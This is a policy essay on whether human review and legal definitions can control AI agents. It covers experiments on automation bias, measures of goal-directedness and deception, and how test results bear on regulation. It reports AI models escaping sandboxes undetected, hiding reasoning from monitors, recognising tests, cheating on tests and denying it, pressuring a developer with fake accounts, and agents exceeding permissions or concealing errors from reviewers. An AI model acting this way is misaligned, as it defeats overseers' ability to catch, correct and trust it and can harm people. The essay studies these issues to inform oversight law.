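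Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, but upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. A score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough to do that. Legal definitions that stop applying when a reviewer decides independently have a similar problem, because a bank buys lending software to influence its decisions.

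Green would require agencies to justify their software in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using the software. The second objection supports this requirement even if reviewers are fairly competent. The first objection is too sweeping if it means that reviewers never help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that sometimes produced wrong scores, and Green acknowledges that staff overrode many of them.

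### Twelve assumptions and some remedies

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached a more hopeful conclusion from similar evidence. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 mistaken assumptions. Two concern the technology, for instance that software will hand over control when it can't handle a case. Seven concern how people and software work together, and three concern the reviewers, who may not know what to do, be able to do it or want to do it well.

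One of these assumptions is that reviewers have in practice the authority they have on paper. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

Explanations can make human oversight worse. In an experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants made significantly less accurate choices when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation. Some laws treat understanding the output as a sign of meaningful review, but a reviewer may understand an explanation perfectly and still be misled by it.

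The EDPS also rejects the idea that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises it. It wants organisations to presume that the system is making the decisions if reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. A legal definition built on that presumption would be much stricter than California's, though the EDPS does not offer it as an interpretation of the law.

On this account, well-designed oversight requires reviewers who can intervene, have the information they need, are free to disagree and intend to protect the people affected. An employer can ask them to record their own judgement before they see the software's output, or have a second person assess the case separately. Another technique comes from airport security, where software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then shows the screeners whether they spotted them. This keeps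 screeners alert and measures how many threats they miss.

Measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch would help inspectors interpret a low rate of disagreement with the software. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether they were right to follow them. If the police had also caught most of a set of planted errors, the 95 per cent would be reassuring.

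EU law doesn't require evidence that a human reviewer reduces the risk. Levitina (2024) points out in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the GDPR requires meaningful human involvement but sets no quality requirements for the human's decisions. She argues that organisations should assess their reviewers as well as their software. The AI Act goes further and requires reviewers to be competent and trained, but a trained reviewer can still miss most errors.

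### What the experiments found

The largest body of evidence concerns accuracy. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary.

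Testing whether a human reviewer makes automated decisions safer requires comparing the same software with and without a reviewer. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding people to an AI system improved accuracy on one task and reduced it on another. In identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. An experienced underwriter might therefore improve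 a mediocre lending tool but make an excellent one worse, though the law would treat both reviews the same way.

The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect. These findings are compatible with the antidepressant experiment if explanations help when the AI is right and mislead when it is wrong.

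As AI overtakes people at more tasks, human reviewers will more often make the average decision less accurate. But a reviewer can also help in ways that an experiment may not measure. For example, a reviewer could ask a borrower why they missed three payments, while a person in an experiment who judges the same photograph as an AI has no chance to ask such questions.

Researchers in the Netherlands tested automation bias more directly by asking participants to assess teachers and showing them a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, and a later test on civil servants found no general automation bias either. However, a reviewer who trusts algorithms and experts equally but too much would show no automation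 bias on this measure. In one of the experiments, participants were also more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a similar weakness in professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions, some advised by an AI designed to reduce bias and others by a biased one. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that participants were just as likely to follow either AI. The fairer AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) emphasised that participants largely ignored the advice. Reviewers who ignore a biased AI protect applicants from its bias but not from their own. The EDPS adds that participants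 tended to put their company's interests before fairness, which better software won't change.

The evidence on military decisions is more encouraging. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. After AI advice, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People seem to become more trusting of AI when they know a little about it, then more selective as they learn more. But these figures don't measure mistakes, because the advice was sometimes right.

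In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how often people switched to an AI's wrong answer. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In rounds where participants could verify the answer themselves, the estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong was 8.3 per cent for a cadet and 18.2 per cent for a member of the public. These estimates adjust for differences such as age and performance in practice rounds.

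The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the study can't prove it, because the cadets volunteered and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which looks too high. It describes counting only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 702 people doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, would have received advice in roughly 1,560 rounds, whether or not it contradicted their first answer, and the paper counts 1,592. The 45 per cent may therefore include many people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

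Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from measuring different things. A reviewer can lower average accuracy by overruling good advice, without showing automation bias. The conditions also differed. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice and could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the hiring and lending professionals had no such guide to who deserved a job or a loan.

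Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A bank's reviewers may therefore be least prepared for a serious error after the agent has been nearly always right for months.

### Random errors and hidden ones

Most of these experiments concern errors that a system makes without trying to hide them. Suppose a bank's agent makes 100 serious errors a month, scattered at random among its loan files, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of them, so 20 get through. If the same 100 errors all fell in places where the reviewer catches only 10 per cent, 90 would get through, even though the reviewer worked just as hard.

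Unintended errors can also cluster in a reviewer's blind spots. The experiment on teachers suggests that reviewers can miss errors that fit their prejudices. But an ordinary scoring tool doesn't target these blind spots. If it misreads blurred documents, for instance, it will do so whether or not the reviewer is likely to notice. A deceptive system hides its errors because doing so serves its goal, so the reviewer is likely to miss them.

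Training can have the same effect without the system planning it, because rewarding an agent for reviewers' approval discourages only the errors they catch. The bank might not be able to tell from its records. Suppose reviewers used to catch 80 of the agent's 100 errors a month and now catch only eight. If they still catch 80 per cent of errors, the agent now makes ten and two get through. If they now catch only 10 per cent, it makes 80 and 72 get through. In both cases the bank sees reviewers catching fewer errors and may conclude that the agent has improved.

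A second reviewer helps much less with hidden errors, even if the two reviewers miss errors independently of each other:

| Where the 100 errors fall | Get past one reviewer | Get past two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| At random, where each reviewer catches 80 per cent | 20 | 4 |
| In places where each reviewer catches 10 per cent | 90 | 81 |

If both reviewers read the same misleading summary, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second figure will be closer to 90. Similarly, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of planted errors may do far worse on the agent's own errors, unless whoever planted the errors knew where the agent was likely to make its own.

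Experiments with ordinary error-prone tools are therefore a poor guide to deceptive systems. In the aircraft experiments, the researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so the wrong advice wasn't adapted to what participants tended to overlook. The people identifying birds seem to have improved on the AI partly because they could tell when to distrust it. They would lose that signal if a system presented its errors as routine cases. The cadets' 8.3 per cent is some evidence of their ability to resist mistaken advice on a task they could check, but it doesn't show how they would do against an agent that selected which evidence they saw.

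Human review can still help against deception. A clumsy lie may be easier to catch than an honest mistake, because it contradicts other records. In the lending example, a reviewer could detect the false reason by checking the applicant's payslips, which the agent didn't write.

Most legal standards for human involvement focus on the reviewer's competence, authority and attention. When the system is deceptive, the source of the reviewer's information matters at least as much. Colorado's standard for human review after an adverse decision requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence. This is better suited to the problem than requiring the reviewer to understand the software's output.

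### When an agent takes thousands of steps

A loan reviewer has a decision to review, but an agent may take hundreds of small steps, none of which looks important. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. If the agent handles 40 items in an hour and the leader spends two minutes checking each, the review takes 80 minutes. Reading a monthly summary would take much less time, but by then the agent might have turned away every journalist who wrote, with a plausible excuse each time.

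Faster software also gives each person more to oversee. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, performed about as well with 20 people as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 did during the Iraq war. This need not make the targeting less accurate, but it leaves far less human attention for each target. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance on software, while having to answer to others reduces it.

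Organisations can check a sample instead. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and a reviewer checks a random 5 per cent. The sample will contain about five harmful actions. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of them will find about four, enough to reveal a problem. One who catches 10 per cent will usually find none and may conclude that the agent is safe. Even a good sample comes too late for people the agent has already harmed, as the EDPS points out. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, but the system's reported confidence is useful only if it is accurate.

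Baum and colleagues propose doing part of the oversight before the agent starts. A person would set the rules, values and limits under which it works, and specify when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the person would inspect logs and the agent's justifications, then revise the rules. The researchers see this as a complement to intervening while the agent works, and argue that it could count as human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act.

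This is more reliable against a misaligned agent when something other than the agent enforces the rules. Separate software can enforce a limit like the refund agent's 50-euro cap. But a rule that the agent must ask when it is unsure depends on the agent asking, and a review of its justifications depends on them being true.

This kind of oversight counts for little under Article 22 and California's ADMT rules, which apply based on whether a person was involved in the individual decision. A manager who set strict limits for a lending agent last month has probably not taken part in today's refusal. An underwriter who studied the file has, even if the agent wrote most of it.

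## Can goal-directedness and deception be measured well enough for law?

An underwriter can read a whole file carefully and still miss a lie that an AI agent put there. Lawmakers could try to address this by attaching duties to systems that experts find to be goal-directed or deceptive. They would need definitions that don't rely on a system's own account of its motives, which proves little. Researchers have written several such definitions, none of which requires deciding whether a machine has a mind. Two draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that people may ascribe goals to something when doing so helps predict its behavior.

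### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it meant to only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. Heading right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and heading left 30 per cent. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left most of the time and lets the mouse learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will change direction. A clockwork mouse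 that always rolls right would have done equally well at first, but it would not change direction.

A thermostat fails this test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way, because such a system's policy no longer changes once training ends. This gives some support to laws that put duties on developers, since much of a simple agent's goal-directedness comes from the process that created it.

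### A score for goal-directedness

The causal definition gives only a yes or no, and the answer can depend on how the tester draws the causal model. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a score instead, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A tester works it out in four steps:

1. Choose the decisions to examine and a possible goal, written as a function that gives each outcome a value.
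2. For every achievable level of success at that goal, find the most random policy that reaches it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does.
3. See which of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the score that pure guessing would get.

In symbols:

MEG(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy and m is one of the policies from step 2. At each decision, s is what the system observes, d is what it chooses and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E_π is the average over what the system does. Because of the logarithm, confident predictions score well when right and very badly when wrong.

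Suppose a system has two options and takes the one that serves the goal 90 per cent of the time. The best available prediction is then also 90 per cent. With logarithms to base 2, which give the answer in bits, the score is:

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ −0.14 − 0.33 + 1 = 0.53

A system that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always serves the goal scores 1. In the paper's example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, using natural logarithms. That is 0.28 of the maximum, matching the calculation above.

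A goal-directedness score shows how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, whatever the goal is and however little power the system has to achieve it. A thermostat that always switches the heating on or off as needed to bring the room closer to the set temperature scores 1. A thermostat wired backwards also scores 1, because a system that always defeats a goal is as predictable as one that always serves it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases. An agent that lies to its overseers nine times out of ten, when lying serves its goal, scores only 0.53. The score alone therefore doesn't show how dangerous a system is.

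Setting a legal threshold would also be awkward, because the score adds up over decisions. A thermostat that chooses between on and off once an hour can reach 8,760 bits in a year, while an agent that chooses once among 1,000 ways of running a power station can reach only about 10 bits. Dividing each score by its maximum would remove this effect, but then the thermostat and the agent could both score 1.

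### What the score depends on

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The goal could be one to four squares long. With a three-square goal, the best policy scored 16.8 for pursuing the official goal. The same policy scored 33.6 for pursuing the goal that a neural network found to fit its behaviour best, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal square. Two competent experts could therefore correctly measure the same policy against different goals and give a court figures that differ by a factor of two.

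The choice of what to measure matters even more outside a grid. Any system with fixed responses looks perfectly goal-directed with respect to its own actions, so a tester who applies the measure only to a language model's text learns little about the model. A tester can also miss a goal by not thinking of it. The lending agent could score highly for keeping defaults down, as the bank wanted, while nobody checked how well the goal of winning underwriters' approval explained its choices. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may mean only a lack of evidence.

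A tester must also be able to run different policies in the system's environment, so a regulator couldn't calculate the score from a company's logs alone. For large systems, the calculation may be impossible in practice. A more helpful result for regulators is that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an earlier one, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome. An inspector looking for a long-term goal can therefore look for signs of it in what the system does now.

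### Deception as a bluff

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of deception that Ward developed earlier with other colleagues. Under this definition, one party deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it.

Belief and intention each have a test based on behaviour. Someone believes a claim if they act as they would after seeing that it was true, and would have acted differently after seeing that it was false. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would have been willing to do something else had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

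In their example, a war game, one side has a 90 per cent chance of being strong and knows whether it is. It can defend or retreat. Its opponent sees only this choice and wants to attack only a weak side. A weak side gets 1 point for retreating and 2 points for not being attacked. If it retreats, revealing its weakness, the opponent attacks and it gets 1 point. If it defends, the opponent assumes it is strong and does not attack, so it gets 2. If it were certain not to be attacked, the weak side would retreat and get all 3 points. Its reason for defending is therefore to prevent the attack, and the bluff meets the definition.

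An investigator could in principle test the lending agent's false reason the same way, by giving the agent the same file again and guaranteeing that the underwriter will approve. If the agent now names the postcode, it probably cited the applicant's employment history the first time to get the approval. If it still cites the employment history, the cause may be an error or a habit. The same test could help explain why the game-playing AI said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

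Sahbane and colleagues' software checks every possible situation, which is easy in a one-move game with two kinds of player, but nobody can check every possible loan file. The software also compares the suspected policy with an honest alternative, and the two sides in a lawsuit might disagree about what that alternative was. Most importantly, the rerun is informative only if the agent behaves as it did the first time, and an agent that recognises the test may not.

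### Grading what an agent can do

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy runs from level 0, where the system can act only as a person dictates, to level 5, where it does everything without oversight. Goal complexity runs from having no goal to generating new goals without limit. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can handle.

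An agent's efficacy depends on how much it can change its environment and how much that environment matters. An agent may work in a simulation, in a "mediated" environment where it affects the world only through people, or in the physical world. Limited powers in the physical world and intermediate powers in a mediated environment both rate level 3 out of 5, so a thermostat and a lending agent that works through an underwriter could share a level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these levels heuristics and expect others to refine them. An agent that breaks into a company's live servers doesn't fit any of the three environments well, because it needs no human intermediary and touches no physical object.

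| Definition | What a tester has to do | Result for a reliable thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts | Not an agent, except together with its design process |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Choose a possible goal and run policies in the system's environment | The maximum score |
| Sahbane and colleagues | Rerun the situation with the other party's decision fixed | No deception |
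| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Judge the system's level on four scales | Simple goal, middling efficacy |

The four scales would help a regulator decide how closely to supervise an agent. An agent's grades depend partly on the tools and permissions a company gives the model, which an inspector can check. But an honest agent and a deceptive one with the same tools would get the same grades, because the scales measure what an agent can do rather than what it tends to do.

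### One model and several escape rates

A regulator has to rely on test results to judge a model's tendencies. Suppose a legislature required a licence for any model that escapes its sandbox, an isolated test environment, more than 10 per cent of the time. Whether Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, needed a licence would depend on who counted the escapes.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. The earlier Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent. By this measure, the new model is well below the limit.

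The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a second program checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

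The model refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, and the 45 per cent figure excludes those runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it got out undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs there. Almost all the attempts that needed the most complex actions set off the alarm.

All three percentages can be correct. Anthropic's figure measures what the model did in the company's test scenarios, while AISI's two measure what it could do when asked. A statute could choose one of these measures and specify the test procedure, as drink-driving laws specify a breath test. But unlike the alcohol on a driver's breath, a model's behaviour may change if it expects a test.

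### Models that expect a test

Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic said that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

A model that suspects a test may say so and still behave as it otherwise would. To tell whether suspicion changed its behaviour, testers need runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test, and they have hardly any. Someone who sees no deception in 3,000 independent runs can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the model suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs, getting 3,000 without suspicion takes about 75,000 runs. Even those 3,000 may be unusual cases, or the model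 may have suspected a test without saying so.

Models' awareness of being evaluated also makes it hard to tell why a result improved. During an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about why newer models did better. The improvement could come from better training or from awareness of being evaluated, and so could the later fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent. A regulator would want to know which, because only better training would carry over to ordinary use.

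Making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous. AISI had given its agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happen. By October it could resume most of its testing. A law that required realistic tests of every frontier model would have to allow for such accidents and the pauses that follow them.

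Models' written reasoning, one of the best sources of evidence about their aims, is also becoming less complete. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best in AISI's tests was about six minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty over very long texts. AISI did not estimate how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

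### A penalty on the evidence

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

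A regulator who counted only admitted shortcuts would have seen a large improvement. If a law imposed heavy duties on models whose reasoning revealed bad intentions, developers would have a financial incentive to make such reasoning rarer, and the cheapest way might be to repeat Google's mistake deliberately. Legislators could reduce this risk by forbidding developers to train against such reasoning, but inspectors would then have to examine the training process as well as the finished model.

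### Experts with the same evidence

A company that loses a valuable exemption because of a test score will probably challenge the score. Disputes among evaluators with no legal stake in the result give some idea of how such a challenge might go.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misalignment on eight main claims, including that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Nobody has defined how much risk separates the two ratings, so a court would struggle to say whether a developer had chosen the wrong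 one.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They relied mainly on the limits of what the models could do, rather than on safeguards or alignment training, so this reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

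Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and gave the company the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Even with good access, cooperative experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed its developer's own threshold. METR later examined extensive internal data on a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

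Even one company's account of the same events can change within a month. In July 2026, Anthropic thought the break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, discusses the break-ins together with the AISI incident and attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

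The count of incidents also changed, because Anthropic's first search left out some tests that had internet access and so missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second, much wider search of 481 million test records. That search flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review and found no other case as serious. The wider search makes the result more credible, although a model from the same family did much of the checking.

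### A trigger or a duty to test

These problems count heavily against using goal-directedness or deception as a legal trigger. A company needs to know whether a law applies before it can comply, but test results could vary with the tester, the date and whether the model detects that it is being tested. Such a trigger would be neither precise nor practicable by Schuett's standards. It would also exempt the models best at hiding their deception.

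Courts can't measure human intentions either, but they convict people of fraud by inferring intention from what someone knew, did and stood to gain. This is close to how Sahbane and colleagues define intention. Investigators of AI also have an advantage, because they can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and change one fact. Inferring intention this way is convincing for a particular incident, where there is a record, a false statement and perhaps a victim. It is less convincing as a legal trigger, which has to classify a model before anyone knows what situations it will meet.

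Courts may also attribute intention to machines too readily. In one of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants considered an AI that chose to hack bank accounts. They rated the AI's ability to foresee the result at 68 out of 100 and the user's at 38.

The case for a duty to test and report, which the frontier laws already impose in some form, rests on what imperfect tests have found. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI examined had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. AISI used a monitoring program to find the cheating, then compared the results with cases people had identified by hand to estimate how many the program missed. It therefore treats its counts as lower bounds. In a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, one model used an outside internet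 service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A developer should know about such behavior and report it to a regulator, even without an agreed theory of goals.

Evaluators have also begun to compare results across cases and companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents on two scales, one for deceptiveness and one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user intended. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI companies' internal agents, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The two incident scales depend on judgement, but so do many of the grades that safety inspectors give.

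Tests are better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If a model deceives its evaluators in 20 of 1,000 runs, the finding stands even if the model suspected a test in every run, provided that the evaluators have interpreted those 20 correctly. If it deceives nobody in 1,000 runs, it may be honest or may have recognised the test. A law can therefore reasonably require a developer to investigate, report or hold back a model after a bad result, but it shouldn't exempt the developer from further duties because of a good one.

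A reporting duty works only if someone outside the company can check the evidence. METR came to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because it saw examples that the company had left out of the public version of its report. A regulator with only the public version would have lacked the evidence for that view.

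## Should the law define AI systems by how they pursue goals?

Anyone who drafts a duty to test and report still has to decide which systems it covers. One option is to keep today's broad definitions and improve the duties. Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Science* in 2024 that the law single out agents that plan for the long term. A more recent argument is that legal definitions should not use words such as "reason" and "decide", and that regulators should look at what a company lets its software do.

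### Neutral definitions and better duties

Regulators' attempts to describe agents are a good argument for leaving the legal definitions unchanged. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven descriptions, most of them official, with the documentation of six AI developers. The European Data Protection Supervisor and a European Commission report both use the term "agentic AI" only for systems in which several agents work together. A single model that can run code and write to a live database falls outside both descriptions, though it can do just as much damage. If either description were law, a company could avoid its duties by replacing five cooperating agents with one that does all five jobs.

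A neutral term such as the AI Act's "AI system" covers both arrangements and will probably cover the next one. Regulators can put the technical detail in standards and guidance, which are faster to amend than a statute. The purchasing agent that split a large order to avoid a manager's approval is already an AI system under the Act, but there is no suitable duty to go with that definition. Lawmakers could require any software that spends a company's money to keep a record of each payment and to have a spending limit enforced by a separate program. This rule would work equally well for a language model and a ten-line script.

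By Schuett's criteria, a neutral definition is rarely under-inclusive but highly over-inclusive, since it treats a spam filter and an agent that runs a company's servers alike. The law's duties must then distinguish between the two, so drafters still need a criterion for danger. They can easily find one for spending money, but it is much harder to find one for loss of control, which could start with almost any task.

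### A class of agents that plan

Supporters of a legal definition based on goal pursuit can argue that goal pursuit is the source of the danger. According to the instrumental convergence argument, an agent resists correction because correction interferes with its goal. A model's size and intended use are only rough signs of whether it pursues goals in this way.

Cohen and colleagues define a long-term planning agent, roughly, as an algorithm designed to prefer plans that it expects to do more for a goal over a long period. They argue that tests are unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies of sufficiently capable agents of this kind. They would therefore forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to do so.

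This proposal avoids part of the measurement problem, because an inspector can partly tell what an algorithm is designed to do from how its developer trained it. A developer that rewards an agent for a shop's profits over a whole year can hardly deny that it is training a long-term planner. But without the words "sufficiently capable", the definition would also cover a program that schedules a shipping company's routes for the next six months, so the law would need a capability threshold as well. The word "designed" may also make the definition too narrow. If one company trains a model to complete short tasks, and another connects it to tools and tells it to run a shop for a year, it is unclear whether anyone designed a long-term planner.

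Drafters also have to say which kind of autonomy they mean. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, which they think only the human user has, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means. A law limited to systems that set their own goals would miss most current agents, including the one that took an administrator's password to finish a job for the bank. Extending it to systems that choose their own means would cover that agent, but also a navigation app that picks a route.

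Some proposals in Congress go beyond the pursuit of goals and refer to self-awareness. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a bill about the possibility that AI will become a self-aware "creature" with its own objectives. That possibility may be a reasonable subject for research, but self-awareness would be an unworkable legal trigger because there is no accepted test for it.

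### The precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the best current test of what happens when legislators use such properties to decide when a law applies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a UK bill has the same aim.

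Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary came out before the bill, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as covering AI that "exceeds" human cognition. A system that only matched human performance would meet the summary's first definition but would not fall under the wording Roll Call reports.

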